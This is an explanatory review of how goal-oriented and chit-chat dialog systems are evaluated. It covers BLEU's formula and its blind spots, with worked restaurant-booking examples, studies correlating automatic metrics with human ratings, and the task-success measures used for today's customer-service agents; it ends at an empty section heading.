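# Why BLEU scores and crowdsourced ratings do not show whether dialog systems achieve goals

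## Two kinds of dialog system and the dispute over how to test them

A dialog system is a computer program that converses with people in speech or writing. Researchers call a system goal-oriented if it is meant to achieve a specific result, such as booking a table, finding a train time or answering a question correctly, and chit-chat if it is meant only to keep a conversation going. Around 2015, several research groups began building dialog systems as single neural networks that learn from transcripts of human conversations. They mostly evaluated these systems by asking people, often paid online workers, to rate the replies, or by computing BLEU, a score from machine translation that counts the runs of words a reply shares with the reply a human gave at the same point. Dodge, Gane and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating Prerequisite Qualities for Learning End-to-End Dialog Systems*, objected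 that such tests do not show whether a system can achieve a goal.

### One booking, two designs

In *Learning End-to-End Goal-Oriented Dialog* (2016), Bordes, Boureau and Weston use the example of a customer who wants an expensive British restaurant in London for a party of six. The older way to handle such a request is a pipeline of components, which Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues describe in *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019). Designers first draw up a form with a blank, or slot, for everything the program must find out, in this case cuisine, location, price range and party size. When the customer types "somewhere British in London, there are six of us", a language-understanding component extracts three values. A state tracker enters them on the form and updates it as the conversation goes on, for example if the customer decides on Italian food instead. A dialog manager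 picks the next action based on the current contents of the form, known as the dialog state. Since the price range is still blank, the next action is to ask for it, and a last component words the question. Once the form is full, the program queries a database of restaurants and offers the matches.

This approach works well in a narrow domain but transfers poorly to new ones, because somebody has to write the form. Bordes and colleagues point out that nobody can encode by hand every feature a customer might mention. For example, a customer might ask about a high chair, which the form does not cover.

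An end-to-end dialog system has no form. In the version that Vinyals and Le (2015) describe in *A Neural Conversational Model*, a neural network reads the conversation so far, one word at a time, and then produces a reply, also one word at a time. During training the network receives real conversations, and an algorithm adjusts it to make the recorded replies more probable. If $c$ is the conversation so far and $w_1, w_2, \ldots$ are the words of the human's reply, training pushes up

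$$\sum_t \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1}, c).$$

No term in that sum refers to a table or a price. If the network produces a question about the price range for the London customer, that is because human booking agents asked one at about the same point in similar transcripts. This approach requires no labeling or slot design, and a network trained on millions of sentences can handle many ways of phrasing a request.

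Vinyals and Le acknowledge that their training objective "does not capture the actual objective achieved through human communication", which is usually longer term and involves exchanging information. One of their two data sets came from an IT helpdesk, where every customer had a problem to fix. For the model trained on that data, they report a perplexity of 8, against 18 for a simpler word-sequence model (perplexity is roughly the number of plausible next words at each step, so lower is better). They also print sample sessions, including one in which the person testing the model says that the remote connection now works, but they don't say how many problems the model solved.

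### How the older systems came with tests of goals

An explicit form gives a tester something to check. *The Second Dialog State Tracking Challenge* (Henderson, Thomson and Williams, 2014) describes a competition that used calls from paid callers, who telephoned automated restaurant guides with assigned constraints on area, food type and price. The organisers labelled the correct dialog state at every turn and measured a tracker's accuracy as the share of turns at which its best guess matched the label. In about 40% of the calls the goal changed partway through, so a tracker had to update constraints it had already recorded. An earlier round, reported in *The Dialog State Tracking Challenge* (Williams, Raux and colleagues, 2013), used much the same method on some 15,000 calls, most of them from bus passengers in Pittsburgh.

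Tracking tests show whether a program has correctly registered what the caller wants. Whether the caller then gets it is a further matter, and Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE* (1997), had proposed a way to score that. Each test caller receives a scenario, say a train from Torino to Milano in the evening, and the tester holds a key with the right values, including the answer the caller should come away with (8 p.m.). After the conversation the tester compares the values that caller and system actually exchanged with the key. Two of their example conversations take 23 and 10 utterances to get there, in quite different words, and both match the key completely. To allow for lucky matches, the score is

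$$\kappa = \frac{P(A) - P(E)}{1 - P(E)},$$

where $P(A)$ is the share of values that agree with the key and $P(E)$ the share one would expect to agree by chance. In their invented figures for two train-timetable systems, $P(E)$ is 0.079 for both, and agreement of 0.795 and 0.59 gives $\kappa$ of 0.777 and 0.555.

Deriu and colleagues describe a user's goal as a set of constraints (an expensive British restaurant in London for six people) and requests (perhaps the restaurant's phone number). Task success means that the system met the goal, which a tester checks against a known answer, a database or some other record. Satisfaction means how good the conversation seemed to the user or to somebody reading it, which a tester learns by asking them. A customer who receives a friendly confirmation for a table that nobody reserved may be satisfied at first, even though the task failed. Users' own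 reports of success can also be wrong. Deriu and colleagues cite work in which laboratory users forgot parts of their assigned task and so misjudged whether the system had completed it. Walker and colleagues measured task success and satisfaction separately, but they treated satisfaction as the outside standard and used it to decide how much task success should weigh against drawbacks such as the length of the call.

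BLEU had a small role in testing the older systems. *Recent Advances and Challenges in Task-oriented Dialog System* (2020), a review of the field, lists different tests for each component: slot and intent accuracy for understanding, state accuracy for tracking, task success rate for the choice of actions, and BLEU among the measures for the final wording. BLEU does little harm there, because other tests cover whether the program chose the right thing to say. An end-to-end network has no separate step that chooses what to say, so when its builders reported BLEU, the score had to serve as a measure of the whole system.

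Dodge and colleagues argue against reusing the goal tests for end-to-end systems because these systems keep no explicit state that a tester could compare with the labelled states. They add that labelling states and user intentions in such detail does not scale to large domains with varied language. These objections hold for the tracking competitions but do not fully apply to the scenario key of Walker and colleagues, who say explicitly that the key is used only for evaluation and requires no assumption about how a system works inside. A tester could have callers make the London request to an end-to-end network and check which restaurant they end up with, but this requires callers and a network that can look up information. *A Network-based End-to-End Trainable Task-oriented Dialogue System* (Wen, Vandyke and colleagues, 2016) noted that the chat networks of the time could not interact with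 a database at all. Wen, Vandyke and colleagues' own system combines features of both kinds, since it learns nearly everything from dialogs but keeps slot trackers and a restaurant database, and they could report a task success rate for it.

### People in the loop

Human-in-the-loop evaluation is any test that needs a person to talk to the system or judge it on every run. The person may be a recruit in a laboratory, a customer using a live service, or a worker on a crowdsourcing site such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. In one laboratory study that Deriu and colleagues describe, 36 recruits worked through set tasks by voice with a supervisor in the room. Crowdsourcing made such tests much cheaper, but a research group that changes its system every week still needs new people every week. Each group also tests with different people, which is why Bordes and colleagues object that crowdsourced testing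 prevents researchers from comparing methods in the same setting.

Dodge and colleagues' example of testing with a human in the loop is the Wizard-of-Oz study, in which a hidden person, the wizard, plays the machine. They cite *Fish or Fowl* (Whittaker, Walker and Moore, 2002), which used one to evaluate dialog strategies for restaurants. The wizard typically has a search interface to the database, as in the travel conversations of *Frames* (2017), and types the replies that a program would otherwise produce. Wen and colleagues ran such a study through a crowdsourcing site. Workers playing customers received a task such as finding a Chinese restaurant in the north of Cambridge. Workers playing the wizard recorded on a form what the customer had just asked for, looked at the matches among 99 restaurants and wrote an answer. Each worker contributed a single turn before another worker continued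 the conversation. The study produced about 680 dialogs in roughly three days for about 400 dollars, and the wizards' forms also supplied the slot labels.

That price suggests that labels for a small domain were less of an obstacle than the 2015 argument implies. A Wizard-of-Oz study is also an odd example of what Dodge and colleagues wanted to avoid. It can compare ways of conducting a conversation before anyone has written the program and supply transcripts for training, but it cannot test a finished network, because the network takes no part in it. Dodge and colleagues were concerned about the expense of having people talk to each new network or rate its output.

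### The argument of 2015 and its three claims

In one paragraph of their introduction, Dodge and colleagues argue that older systems had well-defined tests of whether they tracked the user's state or reached the user's goal, while the builders of end-to-end systems relied on very few human scores, on crowdsourcing or on BLEU. In their view, these methods judge only the quality of the language. A good result therefore shows that a system can produce "correct language that could fit in the context of the dialog", but not whether it can conduct a conversation towards a predefined objective. Dodge and colleagues conclude that the tests measure the ability to chit-chat. To fill the gap, they offer a set of tasks about movies in which a program checks each reply against a known answer.

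The argument is strong, since "Your table for six is booked" fits the London conversation equally well whether or not a booking exists. But it rests on what the tests examine, and Dodge and colleagues did not compare BLEU scores or a panel's ratings with measured success. A measure can correlate with something it does not detect directly, as a thermometer reading can help a doctor diagnose an infection. Similarly, the network whose replies most resemble a human booking agent's might also book the most tables. BLEU does not measure success, almost by definition, but whether it tracks success depends on how scores and outcomes are related in actual systems.

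That claim is the first of three in the argument. Checking it means scoring several systems with BLEU, counting the goals each achieves, and seeing whether the scores and counts agree. They might agree only partly, since a score could put a good system above a terrible one but be useless for choosing between two decent ones or for telling whether a particular conversation succeeded.

The claim that human ratings do not track success needs separate evidence, because a rater can notice things that a count of shared words misses. A rater who reads the whole transcript can see that the customer said six and the system booked for four, but a rater who sees only one reply cannot, and neither can see whether the reservation reached the restaurant. Whether ratings track success may therefore depend heavily on what testers show the raters and what they ask them. Dodge and colleagues also complain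 that human ratings do not easily scale, which is a fair point about cost but does not affect whether the ratings are right.

The constructive claim is that researchers can test success automatically, with no person in the loop. This could be false even if the complaints about BLEU and ratings are both correct, and researchers would then be left with slow, expensive tests on people. Dodge and colleagues call good performance on their tasks "necessary but not sufficient" for a working dialog system. A year later Bordes and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the movie tasks, pointed out that in those tasks the system only answers questions and never asks them, but the London booking cannot go through until the system asks about the price.

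In their introduction, Dodge and colleagues treat BLEU and ratings as measures of chit-chat, but later in the paper they call BLEU unsatisfying "especially" for chit-chat, where no clear goal defines success. On that view, BLEU may fall short even for chit-chat, the use their argument still allows.

### The same question about language-model agents

Dialog systems have changed greatly since then, and companies now connect large language models to their order and booking records so that the models can issue refunds or change flights. AI commonly handles routine customer service, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), a trade-press report on a California rule that takes effect on 1 January. The rule requires businesses to try to put a customer who is stuck with a chatbot through to a person within 15 minutes, or call back. The figures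 companies publish often measure neither success nor satisfaction. For example, the headline result in PYMNTS's *L'Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) is handling time, which does not show how many customers had their problem solved.

Developers also have to choose which version of such an agent to deploy. In the usual method, described in *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), one language model plays the customer, another scores the transcript, and developers deploy the version with the higher score. This removes the human from the test, as Dodge and colleagues wanted, but the score is still a judgement of a transcript, and teams commonly validate it against human satisfaction. When three people rated 150 conversations with retail and airline agents, 57.5% of the conversations they found satisfying had failed the customer's task. The failure rate across the whole sample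 was 57.3%, so their satisfaction was almost no help in predicting whether the task had succeeded.

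## What BLEU computes and what it cannot see

Kishore Papineni and three colleagues published BLEU in 2002 so that developers could test every change to a machine-translation program without hiring human judges, as Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn explain in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*. BLEU compares the program's output with a human translation, preferably several, since good translators choose different words. In dialog, a recorded human reply takes the place of the translation.

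### The formula

An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words. BLEU normally uses runs of one to four words, and the calculation starts with the share of the runs in the program's reply that also occur in the reference. For each length $n$ this share, the precision, is

$$p_n = \frac{\sum_g \min(\text{count of } g \text{ in the reply},\ \text{count of } g \text{ in the reference})}{\sum_g \text{count of } g \text{ in the reply}},$$

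where $g$ stands for each different n-gram in the reply. The minimum, which researchers call clipping, stops a program from gaining credit by repetition. If the reference contains "table" once, a reply that consists of "table" four times gets one match out of four. With several references, the cap for each n-gram is its highest count in any one of them.

The score is the geometric mean of the four precisions, multiplied by a brevity penalty $BP$:

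$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad BP = \min\left(1,\ e^{\,1 - r/c}\right).$$

Here $c$ is the length of the program's text and $r$ is the length of the reference, or of the reference closest in length if there are several. Precision alone would favour very short replies. Against the ten-word reference "your table for six at seven on friday is booked", the reply "your table for six" has a precision of 1 for every n-gram length, but the penalty of $e^{-1.5}$ lowers its score to 0.22.

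BLEU multiplies the precisions, so a single zero makes the whole score zero. *Out of the BLEU* (2022), a study of metrics for computer-written code, gives the example of a seven-word text with only the fourth word wrong. Every four-word run includes that word, so the score is 0. This rarely happened in BLEU's original use, because Papineni and colleagues added up the matches over the whole test set before dividing, and some sentence nearly always had a four-word match. Pooling the matches can also give a different result from averaging sentence scores.

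Scoring a single reply with BLEU requires smoothing, which replaces the zeros with small numbers. Chen and Cherry compared seven smoothing methods in *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU* (2014). One adds 1 to both the matches and the totals for runs of two or more words. Another, from the scoring program of the US standards agency NIST, replaces the first zero count with 1/2, the next with 1/4, and so on. According to *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025), the widely used scoring program sacreBLEU now uses exponential decay smoothing by default.

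*A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) introduced the scoring tool sacreBLEU because researchers were publishing scores that could not be compared. A BLEU score depends on the number of references, the smoothing and how the program splits text into words. On a scale of 0 to 100, one English–Finnish translation system scored 22.04 with one reference and 25.25 with two. Differences in splitting and cleaning the text changed scores by up to 1.8 points, more than many of the improvements that papers reported.

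### One table for six

Suppose a customer has asked for a table for six at seven on Friday, and the transcript records the human agent's answer as "your table for six at seven on friday is booked". Reply A is the same sentence with "sunday" in place of "friday". Nine of its ten words match. The wrong word spoils two of the nine two-word runs, three of the eight three-word runs and three of the seven four-word runs, so

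$$\frac{9}{10} \cdot \frac{7}{9} \cdot \frac{5}{8} \cdot \frac{4}{7} = 0.25, \qquad 0.25^{1/4} \approx 0.71.$$

Reply B is "all set , six people , friday , 7 pm". It gives the customer all the information in the reference, but it scores 0 because only the words "six" and "friday" match and no two-word sequence does. Add-one smoothing raises the score to 0.13, and NIST's smoothing raises it to 0.05. Reply C scores 1 because it copies the reference word for word, even though the system never entered a booking in the restaurant's database.

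The table adds three variants, scored the same way. For every row except Reply C, we assume that the restaurant has the right booking.

| Reply | Is it right? | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| A: your table for six at seven on sunday is booked | No, wrong day | 0.71 |
| B: all set , six people , friday , 7 pm | Yes | 0 |
| C: your table for six at seven on friday is booked | No, there is no booking | 1 |
| your table for six at seven this friday is booked | Yes | 0.66 |
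| the table for six at seven on friday is booked | Yes | 0.88 |
| your table for six at seven on friday is cancelled | No | 0.88 |

Changing "your" to "the" lowers the score as much as changing "booked" to "cancelled", because both words are at an end of the sentence and so belong to fewer runs of words than those in the middle. The correct "this friday" scores lower than the incorrect "on sunday" because "on" belongs to one more four-word run than "friday" does.

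BLEU was not designed to grade single sentences, and random differences in wording should even out over thousands of replies. But a system tends to have settled habits of phrasing, and their effect on the score does not even out. On a test set of sentences built like this one, a system that always gets the day right and writes "this friday" would score 0.66 overall, while a system that copies the agents' phrasing and always gets the day wrong would score 0.71. A larger test set would not change the order. BLEU would rank the two systems correctly if both used the agents' exact phrasing, because only errors of fact could then lower their scores. A wrong day does lower the score, but by so little that harmless differences in wording can outweigh it.

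Some researchers now choose to compute BLEU on single sentences. *TensorBLEU* (2025) describes software that computes it for each sentence during training, to use as a network's reward. The paper calls the pooled score "less useful" for this. A booking network trained this way would get a higher reward for Reply A than for Reply B under any of the smoothing methods above.

### Many right replies

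Reply B scores badly because the transcript contains only one of many good answers. Translations can vary too, but the source sentence limits how much. A translator may choose between "booked" and "reserved" but has to keep "Friday". A conversation limits the next reply much less, as *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe et al., 2016) points out. In its example, one speaker suggests a movie, and the recorded answer is that the other hates that stuff and wants to do something active. A reply that welcomes the idea and mentions a new film about Turing would be just as sensible, yet it shares no words with the recorded answer and means the opposite. *A Review of Evaluation Techniques for Social Dialogue Systems* (Cercas Curry, Hastie and Rieser, 2017) concludes that conversation has no "gold standard" of the kind that translation offers.

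The problem is milder when a system is given the content of its reply and doesn't have to work it out from the conversation. Liu and colleagues expect BLEU to work better for the last component of a pipeline, which only has to put a chosen action into words, but they say this needs testing. Even in goal-oriented dialog, several different replies can be appropriate. *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (Gupta, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an emergency call about a break-in. In the recorded reply, the operator asks when it happened, but the operator could equally ask whether anyone is hurt or send someone right away.

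An obvious fix is to collect more references. Gupta and colleagues paid online workers to write four more replies at each of 6,740 points in 1,000 conversations, and scored a system's reply against whichever reference it matched best. In one conversation, a customer asks for the check and a system offers to grab it and come right back. On a version of BLEU that counts runs of at most two words, this reply scored 0.03 against the single recorded reply, "ok, how was everything?", and 0.33 with the extra references. The extra references also changed the rankings. With one reference, three of the four systems scored higher than replies written by people (0.052 to 0.066, against 0.051). With several, the human replies scored well above the best system, at 0.164 against 0.106. Agreement with human ratings levelled off at around four to eight references.

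Transcripts do not supply these extra replies, because each message has only one recorded answer. Galley, Brockett and colleagues (2015) explain that searching for repeated conversations does not help either, because an exact match becomes less likely as more of the preceding conversation is taken into account. They instead searched 29 million Twitter exchanges for replies to similar messages and paid people to rate how well each reply fitted the new conversation. Their metric, deltaBLEU, weights each reference between −1 and 1 according to these ratings, so matching a bad reference lowers the score.

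Negative references could help with the booking if a tester added Reply A as a reference with weight −1. Runs of words that also occur in the good reference would keep their full value, but runs containing "sunday" would count against the reply. The four precisions would fall to 8/10, 5/9, 2/8 and 1/7, and the score would drop from 0.71 to 0.35. That is an improvement, but the tester has to foresee the mistake, and Reply B still scores 0 until somebody writes a reference that resembles it.

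Extra references can also make a false statement look better. Callison-Burch and colleagues note that BLEU puts few limits on combining n-grams from different references. Suppose a restaurant's only free tables are at seven on Friday and at eight on Sunday, and the references are "we have a table at seven on friday" and "we have a table at eight on sunday". The reply "we have a table at eight on friday" is false, but all its single words and two-word runs occur in one reference or the other, and it scores 0.90. Scoring it against only the closer reference, as Gupta and colleagues do, still gives 0.84.

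### Words of equal weight

BLEU gives "friday" no more weight than "on", and Callison-Burch and colleagues observe that leaving out a word that carries meaning lowers the score no more than leaving out a grammatical one. BLEU checks word order only within runs of words. If a sentence has $k$ words and $b$ matching two-word runs, cutting it wherever a two-word run fails to match leaves $k-b$ pieces, which can be arranged in $(k-b)!$ ways without lowering the score. An 18-word translation with 10 matching two-word runs has 40,320 such arrangements, nearly all of them nonsense. Reply A has six, including "is booked sunday your table for six at seven on".

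Two older alternatives match words less strictly. METEOR, from machine translation, pairs up single words and counts shared stems, synonyms and paraphrases as matches. It combines precision with recall, the share of the reference that the reply covers. ROUGE, a family of measures for summaries, includes ROUGE-L, which uses the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. Reply A scores 0.9 on ROUGE-L because nine of the ten words are still in order.

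Other metrics compare meanings through word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, or vector, so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. Liu and colleagues describe three. Greedy matching pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities. Embedding average compares the mean word vectors of the two texts. Vector extrema builds a vector for each text from the most extreme value in each dimension, which tends to favour distinctive words over common ones. These methods can give credit for a paraphrase, but they probably also treat "friday" and "sunday" as similar, because days of the week appear in nearly the same contexts. Liu and colleagues report a related failure, in which the metrics gave a high score to "i'm just so happy for you" as a reply to someone who had just said how sad they were. They suspect this happened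 because the vector for "happy" was close to that for "welcome", a word in the recorded reply.

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, replaced fixed word vectors with vectors from BERT, a neural network whose vector for a word depends on the sentence around it. If $x_i$ are the vectors for the words of the reference $x$ and $\hat{x}_j$ those for the words of the reply $\hat{x}$, all scaled to length 1, the metric is

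$$R = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_i \max_j x_i^\top \hat{x}_j, \qquad P = \frac{1}{|\hat{x}|}\sum_j \max_i x_i^\top \hat{x}_j, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

"BERTScore: Evaluating Text Generation with BERT" gives an example where the reference is "people like foreign cars" and BLEU gives a higher score to "people like visiting places abroad" than to the paraphrase "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore is designed to avoid such mistakes. An optional setting also addresses BLEU's equal weighting of words by multiplying each word's contribution by $-\log$ of the share of reference sentences that contain it. If every confirmation in a test set includes "booked" and one in seven includes "friday", then "booked" gets a weight of 0 and "friday" about 1.95.

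Heavier weights help only if the metric can tell the weighted words apart. Zhang and colleagues tested this on sentence pairs with swapped words, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". They measured how often a metric scores a true paraphrase higher than a false one, where guessing gives 0.5. BLEU reached 0.53 and BERTScore 0.69. A BERT network trained on such pairs reached 0.83, so training helps, but it requires labelled examples.

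Embedding models have even more trouble with numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan et al., 2025) tested 13 of them on questions such as who owns over 15% of a company, each with two answers that differed only in the figure. On average, the models placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time. For single-digit numbers, which cover most restaurant party sizes, the average was 56% and the best model reached 62.5%. The test leaves out dates and compares questions with answers rather than replies with references, so it is only indirect evidence about the booking example. Still, it suggests that using a newer embedding model is not enough to make a metric sensitive to the difference between a party of four and a party of six.

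Researchers have also trained metrics on human ratings. Cercas Curry and colleagues describe one that takes the conversation, the reference and the system's reply as input and predicts the score a person would give, though it tends to favour generic replies. In principle, such a network could learn that the day matters more than the preposition. For a booking, a tester can more simply extract the day, time and party size from the reply and check them exactly, as the dialog-state competitions did with their labels. Reply A would then fail and Reply B would pass. The equal weighting of words is therefore a fault of BLEU and similar metrics, and a tester who knows which facts matter can correct it.

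### What no reference text supplies

BLEU also does not depend on which conversation a reply belongs to. Suppose two systems each handle ten conversations of ten replies and make ten mistakes that lower the score equally. One makes all ten in a single conversation, and the other makes one in every conversation. Their pooled scores are the same, but the first system has nine conversations without a mistake and the second has none. Grouping the scores by conversation would fix this part of the problem.

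It would not fix another part of the problem. Testers normally produce test items as Gupta and colleagues did, by cutting a recorded conversation short and asking the system for the next reply. Every item therefore starts from what the human agent had said. If the system forgets to ask for the party size, the next item begins as though it had asked, so the mistake has no consequences. Liu and colleagues suggest metrics that also take the preceding conversation into account, which could catch a reply that contradicts the customer's request. But once the system does something different from the human agent, there is no reference for the rest of the conversation, because the transcript does not contain what the customer would have said next. Comparing complete transcripts would not solve this, since good conversations can take very different routes, as the two train enquiries in Walker and colleagues'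 example did.

Reply C poses the most basic problem. Zhang and colleagues define a metric of this type as a function $f(x, \hat{x})$ of a reference and a reply. Both sentences are the same whether or not the restaurant has the booking, so $f$ has the same value. This holds for BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR, BERTScore and any trained metric with the same inputs. Adding references or the earlier conversation changes nothing if those are also the same in both cases. To tell a real booking from one that was never made, a test also needs the database or some other record of what the system did.

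A tester can narrow the gap by making the system write its actions as text, such as a command that names the restaurant, day and party size, and comparing that command with the one in the transcript. This checks what the system tried to do as well as what it told the customer, and requiring an exact match avoids the problem with partial credit. But the recorded command may be out of date. If the restaurant was free on the Friday in the transcript but is full on the Friday of the test, the system should apologize. A system that instead sends the recorded command and repeats the agent's confirmation gets full marks, even though the customer has no table.

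## Studies comparing BLEU with human judgement

The formula shows which mistakes BLEU scores can fail to reflect, but not how often those mistakes matter in real systems' output. Researchers have mostly studied this by collecting human ratings of replies and correlating them with BLEU scores. They use two coefficients, which range from −1 to 1. Pearson's coefficient measures how close the pairs of scores lie to a straight line. Spearman's uses ranks instead of scores, so it measures only how closely the order of the replies by BLEU score matches their order by human rating.

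### Twitter chat and Ubuntu help

Most later studies build on a comparison by Liu and colleagues, who took 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from a collection of technical-help chats about the Ubuntu operating system. For each conversation they assembled five possible replies: a random one from elsewhere in the data, two that retrieval programs picked from existing replies, one that a neural network generated, and one that a person wrote for the study. Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated the replies from 1 (not appropriate or sensible) to 5 (very reasonable). The researchers excluded two volunteers whose ratings agreed too little with the others'.

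On Twitter, BLEU-4, the usual version, which compares runs of up to four words, had a Spearman correlation of 0.34 with the ratings. On Ubuntu it was 0.12, which was not statistically significant. When the researchers split the volunteers into two random halves, the two halves' average ratings correlated at about 0.95 on both data sets. That is a demanding standard for a metric, because averaging cancels out individual disagreements.

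With only 100 replies per data set, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.15 to 0.50 for the Twitter figure and −0.08 to 0.31 for the Ubuntu figure, so the study cannot show that BLEU does worse on technical help than on chat. Only four of the BLEU-4 scores exceeded one billionth. BLEU-4 could still rank the replies because smoothing left tiny differences that depended on matching single words and word pairs. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend BLEU-2, which matches runs of at most two words, to anyone who insists on using BLEU for dialog.

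A year later, a team that included several of the same researchers found that every utterance in the Twitter data still began with a speaker marker, left over from preparing the text for one of the neural networks (Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2017, *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*). The markers had nothing to do with what people wrote, but they created two-word matches between replies and references. Without the markers, no version of BLEU had a significant correlation with the ratings. The table gives the Spearman correlations.

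| Metric | Twitter, as first published | Twitter, markers removed | Ubuntu, as first published |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.17 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-3 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.05 |

Liu and colleagues also tested whether BLEU responds to things that readers ignore. Removing punctuation and stopwords (very common words such as "the") lowered BLEU-2's correlation with human ratings on Twitter from 0.36 to 0.20. They did this before anyone had noticed the markers, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop comes from the common words. The effect of length is clearer. Replies within six words of the reference's length averaged 0.17 on BLEU-1, and the others averaged 0.10. The volunteers rated the two groups almost the same, at 2.66 and 2.57.

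Lowe and colleagues then repeated the comparison on a much larger set of 4,104 replies to 1,026 Twitter conversations, rated by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. BLEU-4 had a Spearman correlation of 0.05 with the workers' ratings. The correlation is statistically significant because the sample is so large, but BLEU-4's ranking accounts for only about 0.3% of the variation in the workers' ranking. Each reply had only one rating, and noise in single ratings lowers any correlation, but it cannot be the main explanation, because a metric that the team trained on similar ratings reached 0.43 on a held-out part of the same data, where BLEU-4 reached 0.06.

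### From single replies to whole systems

Developers mostly use BLEU to choose between systems, and for this purpose it has done better. Sordoni, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Neural Network Approach to Context-Sensitive Generation of Conversational Responses*, tested several programs on 2,114 Twitter exchanges. They collected extra references by much the same search that the deltaBLEU team later used, but kept only the replies that crowd workers rated at least 4 out of 5. This gave 3.6 references on average. On a scale of 0 to 100, the scores were:

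| Source of the replies | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Random Twitter replies | 0.33 |
| A machine-translation system trained to "translate" messages into replies | 3.21 |
| People | 6.08 |

The score for people comes from comparing one reference, chosen at random, with the rest. The ranking is as expected, although even people score only 6 out of 100.

Sordoni and colleagues also showed crowd workers pairs of replies and asked which was better. In all seven comparisons, the workers preferred the side with the higher BLEU score. Human replies beat the output of one machine-translation system by 13.6 percentage points, or roughly 57 to 43, while the margins between programs were small, from 1.5 to 5.3 points. The margins also followed the differences in BLEU quite closely. The next table shows both for the six comparisons between programs. The neural network re-ranked candidate replies from the program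 it was compared with, and "matching" means that the program also counted words shared with the earlier conversation.

| Comparison | Difference in BLEU | Workers' margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural + matching over translation + matching | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| Neural over translation | 0.51 | 1.9 |
| Neural + matching over translation | 0.78 | 3.1 |
| Neural + matching over retrieval + matching | 0.83 | 2.3 |
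| Neural over retrieval | 1.86 | 5.2 |
| Neural + matching over retrieval | 2.73 | 5.3 |

This is good evidence that BLEU can guide the development of a chat system, but the conditions were favourable. The programs in each comparison chose from the same or similar lists of candidates, so their phrasing probably differed little. Their developers had tuned them on separate data to raise BLEU. The search also tended to select references that resembled the original reply, which makes the set of acceptable answers look narrower than it is. The six comparisons provide less evidence than six independent tests would, because they share programs.

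*ΔBLEU* (Galley, Brockett and colleagues, 2015) measured how well BLEU correlates with human ratings. Each data point paired the difference in two systems' BLEU scores on a batch of 100 replies with the difference in their human ratings. Ordinary BLEU reached a Spearman correlation of 0.26 with one reference and 0.34 with several well-rated ones. When badly rated references were added, its correlation fell to 0.32, while deltaBLEU, which weights references by their ratings, reached 0.48. DeltaBLEU requires five people to rate every reference, but only once per test set.

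Galley and colleagues used batches because correlations rise as the unit of comparison grows. A simple model shows why. Suppose system $s$ has true quality $\mu_s$. The human rating of one of its replies is $\mu_s + \delta$, and the BLEU score, in suitable units, is $\mu_s + \kappa_s + \eta$. Here $\delta$ and $\eta$ are chance variations from reply to reply, and $\kappa_s$ is the lasting advantage or disadvantage that the system gets from its style of phrasing. Averaging over $n$ replies divides the variance of the chance terms, $\nu^2$ each, by $n$. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of quality between systems, $\tau^2$ is the variance of the style term, and all the terms are independent, the correlation is

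$$\rho_n = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{(\sigma^2 + \nu^2/n)\,(\sigma^2 + \tau^2 + \nu^2/n)}}.$$

If chance variation is nine times as large as the variation in quality and there are no differences in style, the correlation is 0.1 for single replies and 0.92 for averages of 100. A metric that is nearly useless for grading a single reply can therefore be good at ranking systems. But averaging does not reduce the style term. If style varies as much as quality, the correlation is 0.66 for averages of 100 replies and never passes 0.71, however large the test set. The correlation can even become negative if the better systems have the less typical style, a possibility the formula leaves out.

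*Human vs Automatic Metrics* (2018), a study of programs that turn data into text, found that the correlation between automatic scores and human ratings depends strongly on whether researchers compare individual sentences or whole systems. It argues that comparing sentences is more useful, because developers looking for errors need to know which outputs are bad.

Lowe and colleagues averaged the human ratings for each of four sources of replies: two retrieval programs, a neural network and people. These averages had a Pearson correlation of −0.54 with BLEU-4 and 0.31 with BLEU-2. They conclude that these metrics are "completely deficient" for dialog, but four data points are too few to support that conclusion, because a correlation across so few points has to exceed 0.95 in magnitude to be statistically significant.

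*Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (Ji, Graham and colleagues, 2022) provides a better test. Crowd workers chatted with ten systems and then rated, from 0 to 100, how far they agreed with seven statements, for example that the conversation was fun or that the chatbot stayed on topic. When the researchers repeated the whole experiment, the systems' overall scores had a correlation of 0.97 with those from the first run. BLEU-4 had a correlation of −0.88 with the human scores, so workers tended to give lower ratings to systems with higher BLEU scores.

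Two features of the experiment weaken this result. The BLEU scores came from a fixed test set and the ratings from live conversations, so they measured different texts. The ten systems were also only five designs, each with and without a short invented personality. Still, a correlation that strong is unlikely to be due to chance, and the style term suggests an explanation. The workers preferred every system that selects a human-written reply to every system that composes one word by word. Networks that compose replies tend to use common phrases, which probably match more of the reference text than an apt but unusual human reply does. BLEU agreed with human judgement in Sordoni and colleagues' experiment, where the competing programs drew on the same kind of material.

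### Systems that already know what to say

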